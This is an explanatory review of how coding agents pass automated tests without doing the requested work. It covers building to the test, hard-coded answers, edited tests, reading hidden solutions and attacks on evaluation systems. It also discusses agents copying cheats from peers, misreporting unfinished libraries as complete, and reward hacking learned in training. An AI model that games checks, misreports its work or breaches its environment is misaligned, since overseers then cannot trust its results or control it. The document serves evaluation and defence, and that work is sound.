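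A check can be a sensible stopping rule even where it is a poor grader. Iyengar proves that the formula (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N) is exact for a system that generates N candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. If the candidates are treated as arriving in random order, picking a passing one at random is the same as picking the first to arrive, which is what a retry loop does. A loop that stops at its first pass therefore succeeds as often as a system that generates all N candidates, and it usually generates fewer. In simulations based on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first pass matched the success of fixed plans while spending 5–25% less.

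The formula applies to one task at a time, and using an average p can give badly wrong predictions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. With that chance on every problem, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Failures on the same task are therefore correlated, and an agent that has failed nine times is probably working on something it can't do.

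Models tend to fail on the same problems, so switching to another model helps less than it would if their failures were independent. When Iyengar combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B, the gain was 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 that independent failures would have given.

Iyengar also finds that wrong answers from stronger models are more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. On HumanEval, f, the share of wrong solutions that pass, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' work, but they measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Their finding that weaker models' passes are less reliable therefore need not conflict with Iyengar's.

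A stronger model's passes can be more reliable even when its wrong answers pass the tests more often. Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time with f = 0.31, a weak one is right 10% of the time with f = 0.015, and the tests pass all correct work. Then 95% of the strong model's passes are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's, because the strong model makes far fewer errors. A developer who moves to a stronger model can't assume that f stays the same.

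For checks that produce a score, Iyengar traces the effect to the pass mark. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the pass marks so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance. This adjustment isn't possible with an ordinary test suite, which has no pass mark to change.

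How strict a check should be also depends on the number of attempts. In one experiment on SWE-bench Verified, an agent's patches were correct 32.5% of the time without a check. Submitting only patches that a model scored above 0.5 lowered the success rate to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method used no check for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

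### When attempts depend on each other

The discussion so far has assumed that attempts are independent and equally likely to pass, but an agent in a loop usually reads the test output and revises its last attempt. This feedback can raise p. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), where models repair software that fails to build on a different type of processor, three rounds of feedback improved GPT-5's success rate by 26.38%. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that feedback from visible tests turned 80 failures on hidden tests into successes and caused no failures in programs that had previously passed. Because the gains appeared on hidden tests, the revisions did more than fit the programs to the visible ones.

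Feedback can also raise f, because the agent learns from it what the check tests for. In the odds formula, if feedback doubled p from 0.3 to 0.6, the odds before the check would rise by a factor of 3.5. Passes would become more reliable if f stayed below 0.35 and less reliable if it rose above that. More search against visible tests can widen the gap between results on those tests and results on held-out ones, so feedback may not always help.

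Limiting the feedback doesn't necessarily help either. In *Self-Regression-Test*, agents that saw the expected answer passed 90.3% of hidden tests, while agents told only which condition they had violated passed 88.6%. Withholding the answer also didn't narrow the gap between pass rates on exposed and hidden tests.

Independence can fail in other ways. An agent may submit nearly the same wrong repair ten times. A deterministic test then has no new chance to make a mistake, so the loop produces fewer false passes than the formula predicts. The chance of an error can also change during a run. When Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on chains of arithmetic steps, the rate of wrong answers varied so much between steps that a single error rate couldn't describe the data.

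Rerunning the check on unchanged work causes a different problem. If a flaky test passes a wrong repair one time in four, running it up to five times and accepting any pass accepts the repair 76% of the time. Requiring a majority of the five runs to pass cuts this to about 10%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that majority votes over independent checks of the same answer make the verdict more reliable, but model judges may share the same error, which voting can't remove. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every rerun, because otherwise a pass on the fifth try looks the same as a pass on the first.

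## Passing the check without delivering what was asked

A retry loop can accept wrong work by chance. When an agent also revises its work in response to test results, the tests influence what it builds, and it can pass them without delivering what the user asked for. This can happen in three ways.

An agent's work may be correct only for the tested cases. For example, the login agent might write a function that compares only the first eight characters of the password. The function would pass all four tests, but it would also accept any wrong password that starts with the right eight characters.

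An agent may produce the tested behaviour by changing the wrong part of the code. Suppose a website and a phone app share a login function that accepts empty passwords. The owner asks the agent to repair that function, and the tests log in through the website. If the agent instead makes the website's own code reject empty passwords, the tests pass, but the app still accepts them.

Or the agent may cheat the check, for example by editing the null-password test so that it expects the login to succeed.

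Each problem takes different evidence to detect. Trying more passwords on the website would expose the eight-character comparison but not the misplaced repair, because with that repair the website handles every password correctly. To find it, someone has to log in through the app or read the code. Comparing the test files with the originals reveals an edited test.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a kind of false pass in which the agent actively exploits the evaluation. The outcome alone may not distinguish it from an ordinary false pass. An agent could compare only eight characters by mistake, or because it noticed that no test would catch the shortcut.

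### A library the tests never used

Ma and colleagues at Microsoft found misplaced work in a controlled experiment with GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which they ran with Claude Opus 4.7 and with GPT-5.5. The agent had to port a table component from React to Angular, two frameworks for building web pages. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and navigate with the arrow keys. The agent had to deliver a reusable library, a package of parts that other developers can build into their own applications. The instructions asked for standalone building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

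The React version served as the specification, so the table's intended behavior was clear. The 222 tests compared the port with the React version in a browser. Because a library displays nothing until an application uses it, the tests ran on a demo application, which the agent could build however it liked. Agents with access to the tests saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

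The researchers ran each model three times under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no tests and decided for itself when the port was complete. In the second, it could run the tests, and the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the researchers removed that warning and some other guidance, and told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

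| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No tests | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
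| Tests, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. They checked their work with unit tests of small pieces of code, which missed interactive behaviour. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided that its unit tests covered the logic. Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other run scored 161, and in that run the agent built a library without ever running the tests. In seven of the 12 runs, the demo application did work that the library was supposed to do, a serious fault that the scores didn't reflect.

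### Checking whether the library did the work

The tests pass whether the demo calls the library or contains its own copy of the code. Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each port: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. For the 12 runs with tests available, a script checked whether the library had code for each part and whether the demo called it. Of the 48 parts, 12 were in the library but the demo never called them, and 8 were missing from the library. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

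To confirm the audit, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing, then reran the tests for those parts. Some of these tests should fail if the demo depends on the library. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, so the demo must have been using its own copy. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in a Claude run where the audit had found a working connection. Disabling any of the 12 unused parts changed no results, while disabling any of three connected parts caused failures.

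The comparison with the runs that had no tests is weaker than it appears in the table. None of those six runs included a demo, so the agents had none in which to duplicate the library's work. The researchers wrote a demo for each library and connected it themselves. One of the six libraries also lacked its own arrow-key navigation, but the researchers recorded no fault for that part.

Other differences are harder to attribute to the demos. In all three runs without the tests, Claude produced the file developers need to publish the library as a package and 10 or 11 files of its own tests. It produced neither in any of its six runs with the tests, even when the library was fully connected.

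### Why Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking

Ma and colleagues call the pattern "building to the test" and distinguish it from reward hacking, which in most accounts exploits a faulty or leaky measure. Here, a correct port would pass all 222 tests, the agents couldn't read the test code, and the prompts never set passing the tests as the goal. The researchers considered the tests sound but thought they covered only part of the request.

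Whether that excludes reward hacking depends on the definition. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Countdown-Code* that reward hacking requires only a loophole, not a hidden agenda. The tests accepted any demo, with or without a working library behind it, which could count as a loophole. Under either definition, the seven affected runs were false passes for a user who wanted a library.

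Ma and colleagues leave open why the agents did this. The agents may have known that the demo was only a means of testing and gamed it anyway, which would be a failure of integrity. Or they may not have realized that the demo was supposed to use the library, which would be a failure of competence.

The agents' own statements don't settle the question. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and its library lacked three of the four parts. But a Claude agent wrote that it would check what the tests expected in order to find "the minimum implementation needed", and its library was fully connected. Several agents reported that their library was complete when parts of it were missing or unused. Ma and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents didn't notice the problem, but an agent hiding it could have written the same message.

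The experiment covers one task, one coding product and two models, with three runs per condition, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The researchers also conclude that, without prompting, none of their agents tested its work the way a user would, but that may not hold for other models and tasks. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% and Gemini Flash in none.

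Misplaced work can also be much less serious. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe an agent that wrote all seven tests a task called for but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. The agent still passed the benchmark's check. They attribute this to a mismatch between the task and its check, since nothing suggested that the agent used the new file to get a pass.

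### Features that work alone but not together

A much larger study examined the other kind of misleading pass, in which the work fits only the tested cases. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The reference versions of these two have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines of code, respectively.

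Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might ask for all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues reason that a program that truly meets the specification should do equally well on both, so they define the "reward hacking gap" as

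gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely and tended to be larger for longer programs. The abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives 27 points and specifies that this applies to the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

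The longer programs also had far fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test per 96 lines. Tasks over 25,000 lines averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or one per 844 lines. With so much more untested code, the gap could grow even if agents did not try to game the tests.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. Weaker models passed almost as many visible tests but fewer held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that less capable models tend to reward hack more. But weaker models are also worse at designing large programs, which would produce the same pattern.

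The researchers also varied the search strategy, which determines the version of the program that the agent works on next. Linear always continues from the latest version, Autoresearch keeps the version with the best visible score, and AIDE explores several branches and favours the highest-scoring one. No strategy was consistently better. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE, but AIDE also produced the largest gap for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

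Longer searches didn't eliminate the gap, and in several settings the most severe gaps grew. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a similar trend in GPU code. The share of tasks in which the agent sped up an isolated piece of code but not the full training job rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers count all these cases as reward hacking, but a real speedup in one piece of code can fail to noticeably speed up a large job if that code accounts for little of the running time.

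### What different programs do to the gap

Very different programs can produce a gap, as these results from *SpecBench* show.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler that stores the expected answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
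| C compiler developed separately under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

In the database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join, because the features didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues write that this is not deliberate reward hacking. In the generated programs they inspected, failures to combine features were common and deliberate exploits were rare.

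The compiler with the stored answers is one of those exploits, since it recognized the visible test programs and looked up their outputs. The search strategy selected it over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests. Selecting by visible score can therefore favour an exploit even when a genuine attempt is available.

The human-supervised compiler is the clearest evidence that a gap doesn't require gaming. Its developers never used *SpecBench*'s tests, so they couldn't have gamed them. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the test suite used to develop it didn't check for. Its 83.3% score may overstate its performance, because about half of the 299 held-out tests came from that same suite.

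A small gap isn't proof of good work either. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some broken compilers in the experiment had a gap of zero.

### Other reasons for failing held-out tests

A repair can pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones even when the agent hasn't worked against the visible tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) ran repairs written by one system on tests generated by another. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 repairs passed the generated tests before any revision against them, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the figure was 33.0%.

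Reading an agent's code gives a better idea of why it passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents hard programming-contest problems and held back up to ten tests for each problem. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, the agents had nine runs in total that passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. The paper classifies four of these as honest attempts, two as reward hacking and three as heuristics, which handle many inputs but don't solve the whole problem. Another three heuristics passed the held-out tests as well. These numbers are small and come from 2025 models, but they show that held-out tests can flag honest attempts and miss incomplete solutions.

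Khalifa and colleagues make the same distinction between reward hacking and ordinary bugs. One program listed the two visible inputs with their expected answers and returned 0 for everything else, which they count as reward hacking. Another was supposed to calculate how long a series of poisonings lasted, but it handled overlapping poisonings incorrectly. No visible test included an overlap, and they count the error as an ordinary bug.

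A program may also fail held-out tests because they require details the task never mentions. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal (2026) used two model judges to look for such tests. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. When Aggarwal relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of the 2,186 repairs that had failed then passed. A reference program that passes *SpecBench*'s held-out tests shows that the tests can be passed, but not that the specification requires everything they check.

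*SpecBench*'s held-out tests also differ in kind from the visible ones, so the gap combines poor generalization with the added difficulty of making features work together. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, avoids this problem by drawing both sets of cases from the same pool. The versions the coding agents selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some of the shortfall is expected, because choosing the best visible score favours lucky versions. But the code and transcripts showed that the coding agents had fitted their work to the visible cases in 14 of 25 runs.

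An agent that passes the check may also deliver what was asked. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a strong coding agent with precise specifications passed the hidden tests on every unit. Its own tests were incomplete, though. They all still passed after the researchers planted a fault in one service, whose original code had been correct.

### Telling the explanations apart

| | Ma and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
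|---|---|---|
| Main failure | The demo contains the tested behaviour, and the library is unused or incomplete | Features work alone but not together |
| Label | Building to the test | Reward hacking |
| Reason for the label | The tests were honest, and the agents couldn't read their code | The visible score exceeded the held-out score |
| View of the motive | Could be integrity or competence | Mostly not deliberate |
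| Comparison with runs that had no tests? | Yes | No |

Neither team claims that most of these failures were deliberate. Zhao and colleagues apply the term "reward hacking" whenever the visible score exceeds the held-out score, so their evidence doesn't establish intent. A gap between the scores has at least four possible explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
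|---|---|
| The agent gamed the tests | Its code recognizes test inputs, or its transcript shows that it knew about a requirement and skipped it because no test covered it |
| The agent overlooked a requirement | It fixes the fault after a reminder, and nothing in the transcript suggests that it knew earlier |
| The agent lacked the skill | The fault remains even when visible tests cover it |
| The held-out tests are at fault | Competent programmers who have only the specification fail them too |

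Zhao and colleagues tried adding visible tests that combined features. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so 9 points is about one test. The agent evidently could already make the features work together but had lacked either a reason or a prompt to do so. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that those combinations were hard to build.

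Adding tests can't show whether an agent gamed the tests or just overlooked a feature, because an agent that builds only what the tests cover will also build a newly tested feature. Removing the visible tests can show whether they contributed to the fault. If an agent's held-out score is just as low without them, they probably didn't. *SpecBench*'s agents always had visible tests, so its results can't rule out that the agents would have scored just as low without them.

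The remedy depends on the cause. More tests can help an agent that overlooked a requirement, but an agent that lacks the skill needs a stronger model or an easier task. If the agent gamed the tests, the evaluator also has to look for exploits in its code and transcript.

Even with a full transcript, people can disagree about what an agent was doing. Luo and colleagues count a pass as reward hacking only if the evidence shows how the agent exploited the check, that it did so knowingly, and that the exploit affected the grade or was meant to. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 passing runs into legitimate passes, reward hacking and other unearned passes, and they agreed on 31.

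## Reward hacking of the check

Luo and colleagues look for evidence of what an agent knew before they call a pass reward hacking. The standard mathematical definition doesn't involve knowledge at all. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy that stands in for it. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, for which

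J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

where J is the average score that a behaviour earns.

Suppose one of the login tests requires the exact error message "Password required". A correct repair with a different message fails, while a function that rejects every password with that message passes. The tests rank the useless function above the correct repair, so they are hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can behave in any way, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases such as a proxy that gives everything the same score.

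A hackable check does no harm until an agent exploits it. Agents do so through a few kinds of opening:

- The agent can edit, delete or replace the tests.
- The agent can influence the program that produces the verdict, usually because that program runs the agent's code.
- The agent can read the expected answers, the hidden tests or a reference solution.
- The agent knows which inputs the tests use and can treat them as special cases.

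An evaluator can try to close the first three loopholes by protecting files and separating the grader from the agent. The last remains open whenever the agent can see the tests that will be used to grade it.

### How often current models cheat

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

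METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR scored cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
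| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A grader that took every pass at face value would have produced the last one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where a model has to find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system and may not attack anything else. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined attempted to cheat in some runs, and that the frequency didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%.

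Both of these evaluators had to judge whether an action broke the rules. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted shortcuts that a program can monitor. They put the reference solution and the tests for each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into a folder called "admin", and software recorded every time the agent opened them. With no added instruction, five current agents opened the planted files in 23% to 48% of runs. An agent that cheated some other way counted as honest, so the real rates of cheating could be higher.

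Not every recorded access is clearly a hack. The folder's description explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The access rates after an explicit warning, discussed below, are better evidence of rule-breaking.

Two other measurements depend on model judges. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found average hacking rates ranging from 21% for a Kimi agent to 76% for a Claude Opus agent. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful repairs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

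These percentages depend on the benchmark as well as the model. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two older benchmarks, the models hacked 78–100% of the tasks on ImpossibleBench and at most 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but had the lowest hacking rate on ImpossibleBench.

### Tests that honest work can't pass

Much of the difference comes from whether an honest agent can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a model to alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the task description. On the login task, a "one-off" change would make the null-password test require the function to let the user in. A "conflicting" change would keep the original test and add a second one that requires the opposite. The instructions give the description priority over the tests, so an honest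 agent should score 0%, and the benchmark counts every pass as cheating.

On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On short contest problems with a one-off change, it cheated on 2.9%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognized the test inputs or interfered with how the tests compared results.

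Allowing agents several submissions with feedback raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

A pass on an impossible task doesn't always show dishonesty. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", which happened to satisfy the altered test. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Gabor and colleagues argue that correcting a wrong test may be desirable, although the instructions forbade it.

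The EvilGenie benchmark consists mostly of problems that an agent can solve without cheating. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI each hard-coded answers or altered the test program in 0.7% to 2.1% of runs. The tests for the other nine problems rejected some valid answers or contained cases that broke the problem's own rules. Of these nine, Codex hard-coded answers to four, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large.

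Faulty tests can therefore cause false passes as well as false fails, because an agent that can't pass a test honestly may cheat. AISI's most extreme case also involved an impossible task, which AISI had accidentally set up incorrectly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems and triggered a security alert.

It's less clear whether difficulty makes agents cheat more when a task is solvable. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on tasks that took longer to solve, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut takes work to find in a large codebase. In half of the runs where Roth and colleagues' agents hacked, the first hack came within the first quarter of the run, so the agents weren't saving the planted files for a last resort.

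### Cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share work can also learn cheats from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on contest problems from ImpossibleBench. The agents were told not to change the tests or write special cases for the test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete a task as specified.

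When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents broke the rule. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of these agents cheated, even though the record was still empty.

Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Because the groups also differed in whether the agents had a team, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the sentence's effect. But a developer who uses one criterion for both stopping and grading would naturally write a sentence like that, and here it seems to have weakened an explicit ban on cheating.

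Seeing a successful cheat had a larger effect. These results come from separate experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the shared record showed | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

An accepted cheat could show agents that cheating is allowed, how to do it, or both. Agents copied the same code at different rates when only its label changed, so permission matters. But they also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that seeing code that passed the faulty test was useful even without permission.

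Vaid then placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams, warnings worked better before a cheat was recorded as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already recorded as accepted.

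About 80% of all the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also spread inconsistently to new tasks. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if their first record had contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had been empty. In the large networks, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second problem.

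In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents examples of passing code that small open models had written for other tasks after learning to hack in training. With ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. GPT-5.5 was less resistant once it received feedback, producing a hack in later attempts at about 25% of the tasks it initially failed. The Claude models copied more than GPT-5.5 here, but in Vaid's experiments the OpenAI models copied and Claude didn't, so neither study supports a general ranking of developers.

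Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for a hack to spread along a chain of agents. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions, and suppose it is small. The next agent reads k of these submissions, so the chance that one is a hack is about kx. Let θ be the chance that the agent then copies the hack successfully, and u the chance that it passes when it sees no hacks. The new share of hacks among passing submissions is approximately

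(kθ/u) · x

Suppose an agent reads five submissions and copies a lone hack 10% of the time. On an easy task, where it otherwise passes 80% of the time, the hack's share of passing submissions is multiplied at each step by 5 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.6, so the hack dies out. On a hard task, where it otherwise passes 25% of the time, the factor is 2, so the share doubles at each step while it is small. Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest passing submissions to dilute them. In some chains on hard tasks, comments defending a hack also became more common and more persuasive as agents passed the code along.

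When an agent combined the work of one agent that had hacked the check and three that had not, it almost never kept the hack in the final result if code from at least one of those three had also passed.

### The check as a reward in training

Besides stopping runs and grading results, a check can provide the reward in reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, the check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A false pass in a stopping rule affects one run, and a false pass in an evaluation affects one score, but a false pass in training makes similar behaviour more likely in future runs.

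Suppose a model hacks in 1% of its attempts, the hack always passes the check, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. A simple training method trains the model only on the attempts that pass. Each round then multiplies the odds of a hack by 1/0.2, or 5, so the share of hacks rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and 86% over four rounds. Real training also improves the honest attempts, which slows this growth, but hacks have an advantage as long as they pass more often.

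Hu and colleagues trained four open models with a test program that the models' code could manipulate. A stricter program, used only for auditing, checked the same answers. When the prompt described the exploits, the pass rate on the manipulable tests rose for all four models, while the pass rate on the stricter program stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

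The effects may extend beyond coding tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. "Inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed so that it doesn't learn to break instructions, worked better. Later work has found gaps in this protection.

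A model may also learn to pursue whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The copies then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

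A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The trend was weaker or absent on some other tasks. The results also don't show how o3 behaves after safety training.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that models learn to follow the grader because doing so scores well in many different environments. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail even if it starts out rarer than other strategies. If this holds for real models, adding more kinds of training task may not remove the problem.

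### Protecting the tests and the grader

Hiding the tests was the most effective protection in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, cutting cheating to nearly zero on the impossible tasks. However, it lowered success on the ordinary versions because agents lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the success rate on the ordinary versions. Read-only access reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing special cases for the tests.

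Separating the grader from the agent's code prevents another group of exploits. Hu and colleagues' strict program runs each submission in a separate process, calls the required function directly and compares its answers as text. This blocks all three exploits they studied. But the program uses the same test inputs, and for two of the trained models, most submissions that still passed had hard-coded answers. A strict grader can also fail honest work for unrelated reasons, so they didn't treat disagreement between the two grading programs as enough to prove a hack.

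The boundary has to include the network and the surrounding systems too. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, where agents could find published solutions, the agents tried other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. AISI says the attempt it detected failed because its own systems were securely designed. Closing an easy route can therefore lead an agent to try a more damaging one, and securing the whole environment is much more work than locking a test file.

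### Letting the agent give up

An agent needs an honest way to finish when a test is impossible to pass. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging an error in the task for a human. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also caused a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks, presumably because some agents gave up on work they could have done.

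The option to abort isn't enough if the agent has learned that cheating works. All of Vaid's agents could write "ABORT", but 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted still cheated. In training, too, a model will learn to hack despite this option if a hack earns full reward and an honest report of a faulty test earns nothing.

### Telling the agent not to cheat

Clear instructions take little effort to write and can greatly reduce cheating, but they don't work on every model. On contest problems whose tests conflicted with the description, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. Their loosest prompt was to follow the description and pass all the tests. Their strictest was to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor the code to the tests. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated on 33% of the problems. None of the prompts significantly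 changed performance on the ordinary versions of the problems.

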